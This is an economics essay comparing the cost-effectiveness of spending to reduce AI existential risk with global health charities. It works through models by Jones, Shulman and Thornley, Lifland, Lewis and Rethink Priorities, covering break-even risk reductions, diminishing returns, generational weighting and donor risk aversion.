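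In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the US value of a statistical life, about $10 million, to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). That sum covers the rest of a person's life, so Jones spreads it over the years before the danger arrives. If that is 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

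In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to them as the extra chance of living on that the dollar would buy. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three terms:

**s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v**

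Here *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, δ is the remaining risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1 percent and an elasticity of 0.01, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and the best level of spending is about 1.8 percent of GDP. The elasticity of 0.01 is a guess, and Lashkari puts a double question mark beside it in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*.

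In the full calculation, Jones assumes that each further dollar removes less risk and that no amount of spending can remove all of it. His baseline has a 1 percent risk over ten years, half of which is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is halved. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent and a value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

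In a third of the simulations, the optimal spending was zero. In those, the risk was small, or money did little to reduce it, or both. Optimal spending in the baseline case also drops to zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

These recommendations look too high, apparently because the model in the March 2025 version of the paper counts income in ten-year periods and the value of life in years. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to 158 percent of a year's GDP, and it eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. The recommendations also look too high on the baseline inputs, where spending a full year's GDP of $85,000 per person removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. The first dollars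 spent return more than the average, but still only about 40 cents each.

Jones's general point holds if the risk is higher than his baseline. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, with the other inputs unchanged, the first dollars spent return about two dollars each, so a reader who accepts the survey can conclude that large spending is worthwhile for people alive today. Reaching that conclusion at a risk of 1 percent requires more optimism about what the money can do.

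Using a separate model, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a well-meaning planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid the risk of catastrophe, even if its probability were as low as the estimate attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payment makes a good outcome certain. Their 10 percent is therefore the most it would be worth paying for complete safety, which is not currently available.

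Shulman and Thornley think that a government that took the astronomical value of the future seriously would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would never accept this. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, which avoids the problem. Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to cut the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

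In a world of 9 billion people, such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of Americans, so the package saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that figure, a central value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

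### Why passing that test does not put AI ahead of bed nets

A cost-benefit test compares a safety programme with leaving the money in taxpayers' pockets. A donor choosing between causes would compare it with bed nets, which are a much higher standard. At $10 million a life, $1 billion of government spending passes the cost-benefit test if it saves 100 Americans in expectation. In a population of 340 million, that takes a risk reduction of about 0.003 basis points. To match global health, the reduction would have to be about 80 times larger. A programme between those two figures is good value for American taxpayers but worse than bed nets for a donor who counts every life equally.

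Shulman and Thornley's package falls in that range. The table counts the 5 billion deaths in their definition of a global catastrophe and doesn't discount future lives.

| Risk removed by $400 billion | Cost per American life saved | Cost per life saved worldwide | Global health's lead at $5,000 per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $2.2 million | $80,000 | 16 times |
| 0.5 percentage points | $440,000 | $16,000 | 3.2 times |

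Global health has a clear lead in the first row, and the two are close in the second. Shulman and Thornley were advising governments and made no claim about charities, so this comparison is not a criticism of them. We also can't learn much from it about AI work on its own, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, and most of the rest goes on pandemics. To match bed nets, that $10 billion would have to remove 0.04 percentage points of risk. If the whole package removes 0.5 points, AI work would need to provide only 8 percent of the reduction, which seems quite possible, but if the package removes 0.1 points, that share rises to 40 percent. Shulman and Thornley don't say how the reduction divides among the three dangers.

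Jones's baseline is much less favorable to AI safety spending. If spending a year of US GDP removes half of the removable risk, the first billion dollars removes only about 0.001 basis points, and bed nets are roughly 200 times better. This gap probably reflects the model more than AI safety itself, because Jones needed a curve that could describe spending trillions of dollars, and the first grants in a young field may achieve far more than such a curve implies. Still, his results can't show that the next billion dollars for AI safety would beat global health charities.

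Valuing every life in the world at $10 million would count the foreigners the AI programme protects, about 23 for every American, but bed nets would then return $2,000 for every dollar spent. The break-even doesn't change, because this only multiplies the count of present lives by a constant.

### How willingness to pay favors the lives of richer people

The ranking can change if we value each person's life at what that person would pay to protect it. Richer people can pay more, so the value of a statistical life rises with income. In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) notes that European estimates are about half the American ones, in line with GDP per head. Studies that Lashkari cites put the income elasticity between about 0.5 and 1, so a 10 percent higher income goes with a value of life roughly 5 to 10 percent higher.

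With an elasticity of 1, the value of a life is proportional to income. World income averages about $12,000 per person. If income where the charities work averages $1,500, a figure chosen for illustration, the average victim of a worldwide catastrophe counts eight times as much as a child saved from malaria. The break-even then falls from 0.24 to 0.03 basis points per billion, and at Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1 basis points, AI risk goes from trailing global health by a factor of 2.4 to leading it by a factor of 3.3. Each programme saves as many lives as before, but AI risk gains because a catastrophe that kills everyone also kills rich people, while malaria kills mostly poor children. At an elasticity of 0.5, the average victim counts less than three times as much, and the two causes come out roughly level.

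Willingness to pay makes sense when a government spends people's own money on their own safety. A family living on $1,500 a year may have good reason to prefer food or school fees to a slightly lower risk of death, and a government that made them buy more safety would leave them worse off. But a donor's money reaches people who could never have afforded the protection themselves. Few donors who say they count present lives equally would accept that a rich person's death matters eight times as much as a poor child's.

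### Who would pay

Jones doesn't say who should spend the money, and Chevalier asks what happens if national governments do. Car safety rules and vaccines mainly protect the people who pay for them, but a country that prevents human extinction also protects countries that paid nothing, so each country has a reason to wait for the others. Shulman and Thornley see the same difficulty. On their cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of nations that shared the bill.

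To test what governments pay, Chevalier estimates that US planetary defence cost at most $3 billion and reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each. This is 150 times what a charity spends to save a life, but only a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would justify. Public hostility doesn't seem to explain why spending is below Jones's figure, because only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey thought NASA should not take on the task. Chevalier suggests that people may find small probabilities hard to judge, or may not regard extinction as being as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

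She expects AI risk to be harder to manage than asteroid risk because a country that keeps building AI while others hold back may gain a great deal, whereas nobody gains from leaving an asteroid on course. Jones describes the same problem among AI companies in his interview with Gilson. Each company stays in the race because it thinks the race will continue without it and that it might be safer than its rivals.

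Government neglect gives donors an option that Alexander's sum leaves out, which is to pay for advocacy instead of research. If a campaign persuades a government to fund Shulman and Thornley's package with money that would otherwise have saved no lives, then at $80,000 per life worldwide, each donated dollar has to bring in $16 of government spending to match bed nets. At $16,000 per life, it has to bring in just over $3. Successful campaigns can do better than that, but most campaigns fail, and the average has to include the failures. Chevalier reported in September 2025 that Congress and the president had kept up planetary defence spending in their 2026 budgets while reducing spending on AI risk.

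## The view that the two causes are close when present lives or life-years are counted

Neither Alexander nor Nanda estimated how much risk a dollar of AI work removes, but Lifland tried to in 2022. He found it suspicious that advocates told people to work on existential risk whether or not those people cared about future generations. He therefore counted only present people and compared the cost of saving one life through each cause. His figures were $375 for AI work, $125 to $1,250 for projects that just meet a proposed funding bar for existential risk in general, and $4,500 for global health, based on GiveWell's estimate at the time. Lifland called the causes approximately equal and concluded that ranking existential risk far ahead may require caring about future people.

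### How $375 and $4,500 can count as roughly equal

Lifland started from Toby Ord's estimate that unaligned AI has about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* lists beside Ord's figures for other threats. 80,000 Hours gives advice on careers, and some years before Lifland wrote, it had estimated that another $100 million a year would lower AI risk by 1 percent. Lifland didn't know how many years of spending that meant, so he assumed 30, for a total of $3 billion. He also wasn't sure whether the 1 percent was relative or absolute, and he took it as relative. The cost per life is then:

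**$3 billion ÷ (8 billion people × 10 percent × 1 percent) = $375**

The $3 billion buys 10 basis points, or about 3.3 per billion.

Changing just one guess can change the cost per life a lot. Assuming ten years of spending instead of 30 would lower it to $125, and assuming an absolute rather than relative 1 percent reduction in risk would, on its own, lower it to $37.50. A chance of about 4 percent for a major AI disaster, which 80,000 Hours gets by combining two answers from a survey of AI researchers, would raise the cost to $940. The formula also assumes that all 8 billion people die. If only one in ten existential catastrophes killed everyone and the rest killed no one, AI work would cost $3,750 per life, barely less than global health.

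The gap between $375 and $4,500 is a factor of twelve. Lifland explained that by "approximately" he meant within a factor of 10 to 100, because the estimates were so fragile, and that such a difference between well-supported estimates would be a huge deal. The tenfold limit set earlier for calling the causes close is stricter, and twelve falls just outside it. With GiveWell's current range of $3,500 to $5,500 per life, AI work leads by a factor of 9 to 15, so whether the causes count as close depends on which charity AI work is compared with.

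Lifland's figure for biosecurity shows why he allowed such a wide margin for error. A paper he cited estimated that $250 billion would cut biological risk by 1 percent. Combined with Ord's 3 percent for that risk, this gives about $104,000 per life, 23 times the figure for global health. Lifland entered $1,000 instead, because the paper's estimate was meant to be conservative and he thought the same work would probably also prevent smaller pandemics, which are more likely than the worst ones. Both reasons are sensible, but together they lowered the figure about a hundredfold. When one cause's estimate can change that much, a twelvefold difference between two others is not strong evidence that one is more cost-effective.

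The range of $125 to $1,250 is weaker evidence than the $375 figure. It comes from Zhang's proposal for a fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each basis point of existential risk removed. A commenter objected that the amount a fund is willing to pay doesn't show that projects of that quality exist. Zhang described the range as off-the-cuff and thought it needed a moderate penalty when only present people count, because some of the projects Zhang had in mind would help civilisation recover from a disaster that would kill most people alive today.

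### Diminishing returns

Lifland's $375 is an average over $3 billion of spending, not the cost at the margin. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, raised this in a comment on Lifland's comparison. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk is very cost-effective, but he expected the world to spend at least tens of billions, and maybe hundreds, over the next few decades. A further donation adds to the end of that sum, where he thought returns are probably 10 to 100 times lower.

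Those guesses fit together if returns are logarithmic, which was roughly Todd's view. Each doubling of total spending then removes the same amount of risk, so the effect of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. At $10 billion it is a tenth of what it was at $1 billion, and at $100 billion it is a hundredth. If early spending removed 3.3 basis points of risk per billion dollars, Todd's discount implies that the next billion would remove between 0.033 and 0.33. Counting present lives, AI work beats global health by a factor of 1.4 at the top of that range and loses by a factor of 7 at the bottom.

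Todd had made a similar calculation in an earlier newsletter. He wrote that anyone who can cut existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion saves present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities do. This break-even point is 0.43 basis points per billion dollars, higher than the running example's 0.24 because it implies a cost of only about $3,000 per life. He thought the first percentage point might cost $10 billion, which would make it about 20 times as cost-effective as the charities, and the next might cost $100 billion or more, which would make it at most about twice as cost-effective. The newsletter called existential risk a contender for the top cause even when only the present generation counts, but in the discussion with Lifland, Todd said that advising such donors to give to existential risk "seems likely wrong".

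Lifland found it plausible, but not obvious, that the first billion is so effective. AI safety had not yet settled on basic methods, so there might be few easy wins to use up, and he wasn't sure that past work, apart from building the field, had done more good than harm. If his doubts are right, returns fall less steeply than Todd thought, but $375 is also too low a starting point. Donors who choose well can sometimes beat the marginal return. Lifland thought funding the Alignment Research Center, a technical safety group, achieved much more than the last dollar spent on AI risk, though he added that founding new global health charities might similarly beat the usual benchmark.

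### Present people who die before the catastrophe

Lifland's formula assumes that all 8 billion people will be alive when the catastrophe comes. Ord's 10 percent estimate covers a hundred years, during which nearly everyone alive today will die of something else. A commenter pointed out that the loss to present people therefore shrinks each year, because fewer of them remain and those who do are older.

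A simple model gives the size of the correction. It assumes that everyone lives to exactly 80 and that the same number of people are at each age, so the average person has 40 years left, as in the running example.

| When the catastrophe comes | Present people still alive | Average years each has left | Life-years lost, compared with a catastrophe today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 percent | 40 | 100 percent |
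| In 20 years | 75 percent | 30 | 56 percent |
| In 50 years | 38 percent | 15 | 14 percent |
| At any time in the next century, with equal probability | 40 percent | 27 | 27 percent |

If the risk is spread evenly over the century, Lifland's $375 rises to about $940, and AI's lead over his figure for global health falls from a factor of 12 to about 5. But Lifland thought an AI takeover might be only 10 to 20 years away. In that case, at least three quarters of today's people would still be alive, and the cost would rise to $500 at most. The correction therefore matters much less to someone who expects advanced AI soon than to someone who expects it late in the century. These figures assume ordinary lifespans, which advanced AI might lengthen.

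80,000 Hours multiplies a 3 percent chance of extinction by a mid-century population of about 10 billion to get 300 million expected deaths. It presents this total as the impact on the present generation, although many of the 10 billion have not been born yet.

### Lewis's price for a year of life

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, avoided the problem by modelling a single year. He was testing the common belief that reducing extinction risk is worth little unless the total view is true, and he counted life-years instead of lives.

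Lewis estimated that the 7.6 billion people then alive had 32.5 years left on average, or 247 billion in total, by subtracting their mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5. This undercounts a little, because people who have already reached 70 can expect to live well past 70.5. He assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, or 1 in 10,000 each year. He imagined a project that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the risk by a hundredth of its value, a figure he borrowed loosely from work on biosecurity by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Each year of the project would remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which is worth 247,000 life-years, at about $4,000 per life-year.

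Lewis entered ranges instead of single numbers, and his simulation gave a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a spread from $1,500 to $26,000. The global health benchmark is $5,000 for 60 years of life, or about $83 per life-year. Global health therefore appears to be 110 times as cost-effective, which reverses the order Lifland found.

Some of that factor probably comes from the averaging. Suppose $1,000 is equally likely to buy one year of life or a tenth of a year. The cost per year is $1,000 in the first case and $10,000 in the second, which averages $5,500. But $1,000 buys 0.55 years in expectation, or one year for about $1,800. Averaging the costs gives too much weight to the cases where the money does little. Lewis also reported that his project saves about 330,000 life-years a year in expectation, or $3,000 each. On that figure global health leads by a factor of 36, which is the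 fairer comparison for a donor who goes by expected value.

The result depends heavily on whether the $1 billion is spent once or every year. One commenter took it as a single payment covering the whole century and got about $40 per life-year, half the benchmark's cost. Lewis replied that he meant $1 billion every year, and agreed that a single payment with the same effect would be a hundred times as good. Adjusting for health changes the result far less. Lewis noted that even a factor-of-two change would require everyone who goes on living to be about as badly off as someone with major depression or blindness.

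Other readers thought he had left out some benefits, because work that prevents extinction also prevents disasters that kill, say, 100 million people. One commenter would not have been very surprised if counting these disasters raised the work's estimated value tenfold, which would cut global health's lead from a factor of 36 to about 4. The point is stronger for Lewis's model, which covers every cause of extinction, than for AI alone, because a pandemic can kill any share of the population. Zhang thought an AI catastrophe would tend to kill either nearly everyone or nearly no one.

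The single-year model also leaves open who counts in later years. On some person-affecting views, people who will exist whatever we do count as much as people alive now, so planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer is still wrong. On such a view, the stakes would hardly fall as people alive today die of old age. But who gets born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, and almost any large project changes that timing. A commenter argued that even telling people about work on extinction risk would change the identity of everyone born later, which would mean that almost no one except people already alive will exist whatever we do.

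Lewis wrote that reducing extinction risk compares well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare but badly with the best global health programmes. He did not claim that the causes were close, and he wrote that we should be suspicious if one cause came out best on every moral view. But he also thought his inputs were cautious by the standards of people who work on these risks, and that a donor who thought the risk was higher or easier to reduce might reasonably rank reducing it first.

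### Why Lifland and Lewis disagree

Lifland counted lives and Lewis counted life-years, but applying both sets of assumptions to the running example shows that this difference explains little of why they reached opposite results.

| | Lifland (AI risk) | Lewis (all extinction risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over the century | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| Cost of cutting that risk by a hundredth | $3 billion | $100 billion |
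| Risk reduction per billion | 3.3 basis points | 0.01 basis points |
| Result in present lives | AI leads by 14 | Global health leads by 24 |
| Result in remaining life-years | AI leads by 9 | Global health leads by 37 |

Lewis's and Lifland's estimates of risk reduction per billion dollars differ by a factor of about 330. They differ by a factor of 10 on the size of the risk and by a factor of 33 on the cost of removing a hundredth of it. Lewis's $9,200 figure, taken at face value, implies only about 0.004 basis points per billion, which would widen the gap to a factor of 750. Changing the unit while keeping either person's risk estimate changes the result by a factor of 1.5, and global health still ranks above AI risk on Lewis's numbers but not on Lifland's.

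Counting life-years instead of lives raises the relative value of a life saved by charity by a factor of 1.5, because a child saved from malaria gains about 60 years, while the average victim of a catastrophe loses about 40. In the break-even formula, $1 billion of global health buys 12 million life-years and averting the catastrophe saves 328 billion, so the break-even is **0.37 basis points per billion**, against 0.24 for present lives. With Lewis's 32.5 years in place of 40, the factor is 1.8 and the break-even is 0.45. The factor grows if the catastrophe is far off, because the present people who live to see it will be old. In the simple model above, it reaches 2 after 20 years and 4 after 50, which is still far below 330.

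Lewis drew the same conclusion about his own model. He wrote that for people who think the risk or its tractability is ten times higher, "the bulk of disagreement is explained by empirical disagreement" and population ethics has little to do with it. Lifland's sources show the same split. The biosecurity paper's estimate, before Lifland adjusted it, implies 0.012 basis points per billion, almost exactly Lewis's figure, while Lifland's AI estimate is nearly 300 times higher. A later section discusses which kind of estimate deserves more trust for AI.

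Some philosophers with person-affecting views deny that the badness of a death is proportional to the years of life lost. They hold that a two-year-old has only a weak psychological connection to the adult she would become, so her death is less bad for her than a twenty-year-old's would be for him. A commenter on Lewis thought most people with person-affecting views held this position, though he did not. It would lower the estimated value of charities that mostly save children under five. If a small child's lost years had half the weight of other people's, the break-even would fall from 0.37 to 0.18 basis points, below the figure for present lives. An adult's distant years would also lose some weight, since people change between 20 and 80, but that would reduce the value of both causes.

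For a catastrophe that comes soon, counting life-years instead of lives reverses the ranking only if the next billion spent removes between 0.24 and 0.37 basis points of risk. Some estimates fall near this narrow range. One of Lewis's readers had helped build a model at the Centre for Effective Altruism that gave a cost of £2 per QALY for reducing existential risk. In retrospect, the reader thought the cost should be at least 10 to 100 times higher, or £20 to £200, a range that includes the benchmark's $83.

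Another estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum multiplied four guesses:

- an 80 percent chance of human-level AI in our lifetime
- a 5 percent chance that it causes an existential catastrophe
- a 10 percent chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone
- a 1 percent share of the problem that $500 million would solve

The product is 0.4 basis points for $500 million, or 0.8 per billion. At that rate, AI work saves about three times as many present lives as global health work for the same money, and about twice as many life-years. If the $500 million solved 0.3 percent of the problem instead of 1 percent, the two causes would save the same number of present lives, and global health would save 50 percent more life-years.

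## Counting the next few generations

In the same discussion of Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Todd wrote that putting existential risk first probably requires valuing future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. He added that this doesn't require anything like strong longtermism, since future generations also matter in common-sense ethics.

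In 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities tested a modest version of that concern, which she called the common-sense case. It gives equal weight to everyone who lives during the next 120 to 180 years and none to people who live after that. She based the range on how long her own descendants might live. She was in her early twenties and expected any grandchildren to be born in about 40 years and live to about 80, which gives 120 years. Great-great-grandchildren, born in about 100 years and living equally long, would extend the range to 180.

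The cut-off limits how much a donor has to predict. Duffy assumes that population and quality of life stay near today's level or rise slightly, so the numbers don't depend on space settlement or digital minds. They hardly depend on the time of perils either. Even if extinction risk stayed at 20 percent a century forever, humanity could expect to survive for about 128 of the next 150 years. The cut-off is odd as a moral principle, because someone born 190 years from now matters no less than someone born 170 years from now. A donor with a person-affecting view may also refuse to count most of these people because they haven't been born yet.

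### Twelve hypothetical projects

Duffy had no measurements of what existential-risk projects achieve, so she invented twelve, each costing $100 million. Four inputs define a project:

- the chance that it changes the risk at all
- the chance that a change is for the better
- the harm it does if it backfires, as a fraction of the good a success would have done
- the basis points of risk that a success removes, scaled up to $1 billion of spending

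Her simulations turn these into healthy years (DALYs averted) per $1,000, the unit she also uses for bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation.

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points per billion if it succeeds | Expected basis points per billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20 percent | 55 percent | 0.5 to 5 | 0.15 | 13 |
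| Bed nets | – | – | – | – | 19.1 |
| Scenario 4 | 90 percent | 90 percent | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| Scenario 9 | 20 percent | 55 percent | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| Scenario 7 | 90 percent | 90 percent | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |

Scenario 4 has an 81 percent chance of lowering the risk and a 9 percent chance of raising it. If a success removes 2 basis points per billion and a backfire adds a third as much, the expected reduction is 0.81 × 2 − 0.09 × 0.67, or 1.56 basis points, close to Duffy's 1.6. In Scenario 1, a success removes the same amount and the chance of backfiring is also 9 percent, but the chance of success is only 11 percent.

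Duffy graded the projects by how many favorable assumptions each one makes. She put Scenario 1 in her most conservative grade and called Scenario 4 plausible but less conservative, Scenarios 7 and 9 possible but not conservative, and Scenarios 10 to 12 implausible. The grades measure how cautious the assumptions are, not how much evidence supports them, and even the conservative scenarios include some generous assumptions. Duffy assumes that every project lowers the risk on average, and in Scenario 1 she gives $100 million a one in five chance of changing the probability of a catastrophe by any amount.

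The twelve cover existential risk in general, so none is an estimate of AI work specifically. By default, Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness model gives a very large AI alignment project a 97.3 percent chance of having no effect. With that figure in place of 10 percent, Scenario 4 would score 5.6 healthy years, and bed nets would score more than three times as high. A very large project would presumably achieve more if it worked, so this result shows how much the invented inputs matter, not how well AI work performs.

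### Why the threshold is 1.5 basis points

Duffy calls two causes close if they are within a factor of ten of each other. Bed nets score 19.1 healthy years, so a project needs about 190 to be clearly ahead. Scenarios 4 and 5 remove 1.6 and 1.5 basis points per billion and score 188 and 200, which are both very close to that limit. Her main result is therefore that a project has to remove about 1.5 basis points per billion to be ten times as good as bed nets.

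Scenarios 1 to 3 remove less than that and count as close, with bed nets slightly ahead of Scenario 1. Scenarios 6 to 9 lead bed nets by factors of 20 to 44, and the implausible ones by 330 to 3,500. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduces the series that includes Duffy's report, summarises these results as showing that plausible work on existential risk is likely no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health. That is about right for her two most conservative grades, but a donor who thinks Scenario 6 or 7 is realistic would find existential risk work clearly ahead, even without counting anyone born after the cut-off.

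Scenario 7 produces 844 healthy years from 7.2 basis points, or 117 per basis point. Bed nets produce 19.1 healthy years, so a project breaks even with them at 19.1 ÷ 117, or about **0.16 basis points per billion**.

The break-even here is 0.16, compared with 0.37 for remaining life-years in the running example, mostly because this count includes more people. If one basis point per billion is worth 117 healthy years per $1,000, averting a whole catastrophe is worth about 1.17 trillion healthy years. That is roughly a population of 8 billion over the next 150 years, and 3.6 times the 328 billion life-years left to people now alive. This change alone would lower the break-even to 0.10. But Duffy's estimate for bed nets is also higher than the running example's 12 healthy years per $1,000, which raises the break-even to 0.16.

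Her 19.1 equals saving a child with 60 healthy years ahead for about $3,100, well below the $5,500 that GiveWell now estimates for the Against Malaria Foundation. Preventing illness in people who would have survived malaria may account for some of the gap. At the running example's cost, AI work needs about 1 basis point per billion, instead of 1.5, to have a clear lead.

The people Duffy adds therefore matter less than one might expect. Those not yet born contribute about 2.6 times as many life-years as people now alive have left, which is far short of Todd's 10 to 100. The running example's bed nets make the effect of the new unit easy to see:

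| Risk reduction per billion | Remaining life-years | Next few generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis: 0.01 basis points | Global health leads by 37 | Global health leads by 10 |
| Greaves and MacAskill: 0.1 | Global health leads by 3.7 | About level |
| Lifland: 3.3 | AI leads by 9 | AI leads by 33 |

Lifland's estimate now gives AI a clear lead, and Greaves and MacAskill's goes from a modest lead for global health to a tie. The change of unit favors AI work by a factor of 3.6 in every row, while the estimates differ by a factor of 330.

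Even that factor may be too high. The 1.17 trillion healthy years are about what humanity would lose if it ended today. If the catastrophe were equally likely to come at any time in the next 150 years, the average loss would be half as large, and the running example's break-even would double from 0.10 to 0.20. Duffy acknowledges that timing matters and that her model leaves it out. The correction is small for someone who expects the danger from AI within 20 years, because at least 130 of the 150 years would still be at stake.

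Children saved from malaria may also have children and grandchildren before the cut-off. A donor who counts the descendants of people saved by work on AI risk should count these too, but Duffy's models include only direct effects. If the lives saved raised the population proportionally for the whole period, the break-even would return to 0.24, the figure for present lives, but the real increase in population is probably smaller.

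Her model also assumes that returns don't diminish. At the optimistic end of Todd's guess, the next dollar does a tenth as much as the early ones. Scenario 4 would then fall from 1.6 basis points to 0.16 and tie with bed nets.

### Donors who dislike long shots

Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, but Scenario 7 has an 81 percent chance of lowering the risk, compared with 11 percent for Scenario 9. Many donors would prefer Scenario 7. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy modelled three attitudes that go beyond expected value. Some donors want above all to avoid the worst states of the world, such as extinction. Others want to make a difference, and particularly dislike spending money that does nothing or does harm. Donors who are averse to ambiguity are wary of acting on poorly known probabilities.

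Suppose a donor can save 10 people for certain or take a chance of saving 1,000. Expected value favors the gamble if the chance is above 1 percent, but a cautious donor might require 3 percent. One of Duffy's models of difference-making adapts a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. It ranks the possible results of the donation from worst to best and gives the worse ones more weight than their probabilities alone would. The cautious donor treats a 3 percent chance of saving 1,000 as if it were 1 percent. A simple rule with this effect raises the chance of doing better to the power of 1.31, since 0.03 to that power is about 0.01.

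Scenario 4 shows how much this can matter. With the single numbers used earlier, a successful $100 million project reduces risk by 0.2 basis points. Allowing for the chance of failure, the project has about a 1 in 62,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 1.7 million chance of causing one. The rule shrinks the chance of preventing a catastrophe. It also shrinks the chance of not causing one, which makes the harm count for more.

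| Chance of saving 1,000 the donor requires | Preventing a catastrophe counts as | Causing one counts as | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (expected value) | 1 in 62,000 | 1 in 1.7 million | about 180 |
| 2 percent | 1 in 440,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | about 19 |
| 3 percent | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1.3 million | about −3 |

The same rule barely lowers the value of bed nets, because spending $100 million on them is almost certain to save lives. A donor who requires 2 percent would therefore rate the two causes equally, and one who requires 3 percent would rather do nothing than fund Scenario 4. Rethink Priorities reports that, in its fuller model, a donor who requires 3 percent would also fund none of the existential-risk projects.

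A donor can also count lowering the *probability* of a catastrophe as making a difference, whether or not the catastrophe would have happened. The donor's worry is then that the project may have left the risk unchanged or raised it. Duffy models this by running many simulations, each with its own expected effect, and giving extra weight to the worst of them. The next table compares her nine less implausible projects with bed nets under each attitude.

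| Attitude | Scenarios 4, 6, 7 (likely to help) | Scenarios 3, 5, 8 (likely to have an effect, may well backfire) | Scenarios 1, 2, 9 (unlikely to have an effect, may well backfire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value only | 10 to 44 times as good | 5 to 22 times as good | 0.7 to 42 times as good |
| Slightly averse to preventing no catastrophe, or causing one | Worth funding, but mostly less than ten times as good | Worse than doing nothing | Worse than doing nothing |
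| Averse to failing to lower the probability | Still valuable; if strongly averse, only 6 and 7 beat bed nets | Worth funding, but less than ten times as good | Lose value; if strongly averse, usually worse than doing nothing |
| Averse to the worst states of the world | Gain on bed nets | Gain on bed nets | Gain on bed nets, unless the donor is also strongly averse to ambiguity |

Risk aversion can thus favor either cause, depending on what the donor is averse to. It also affects choices within global health. Rethink Priorities modelled a campaign for road safety laws with about a 24 percent chance of success and roughly the same expected value as bed nets. Low to moderate aversion to making no difference cuts the campaign's value relative to bed nets by at least half.

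Counting more generations can't persuade the donor in the 3 percent row to fund the project. A backfire destroys the same future that a success would save, so whether the project is worth funding depends only on the weighted chances of success and backfire, however large that future is. Duffy's results for longer periods show the same pattern. For a donor with moderate aversion of this kind, Duffy's riskier existential-risk project scores below −1,000 per $1,000 when its effects last 100 to 1,000 years, and below −100,000 when they last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

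There are good reasons to doubt that a donor who cares about other people should be so concerned with making a difference. Suppose a coin toss decides how a flood goes. On heads, 10 people survive without help, and on tails nobody does. One rescue plan saves 10 more people either way, so 20 survive on heads and 10 on tails. Another saves nobody on heads and 21 people on tails, so 10 survive on heads and 21 on tails. Both plans give an even chance of 10 survivors, but the other half of the time the second plan leaves 21 alive instead of 20, so it gives people better prospects overall. A donor who hates making no difference may still choose the first, because the second has an even chance of saving nobody. In the donor's defence, it is usually much easier to estimate what a donation changes than how the whole world will turn out.

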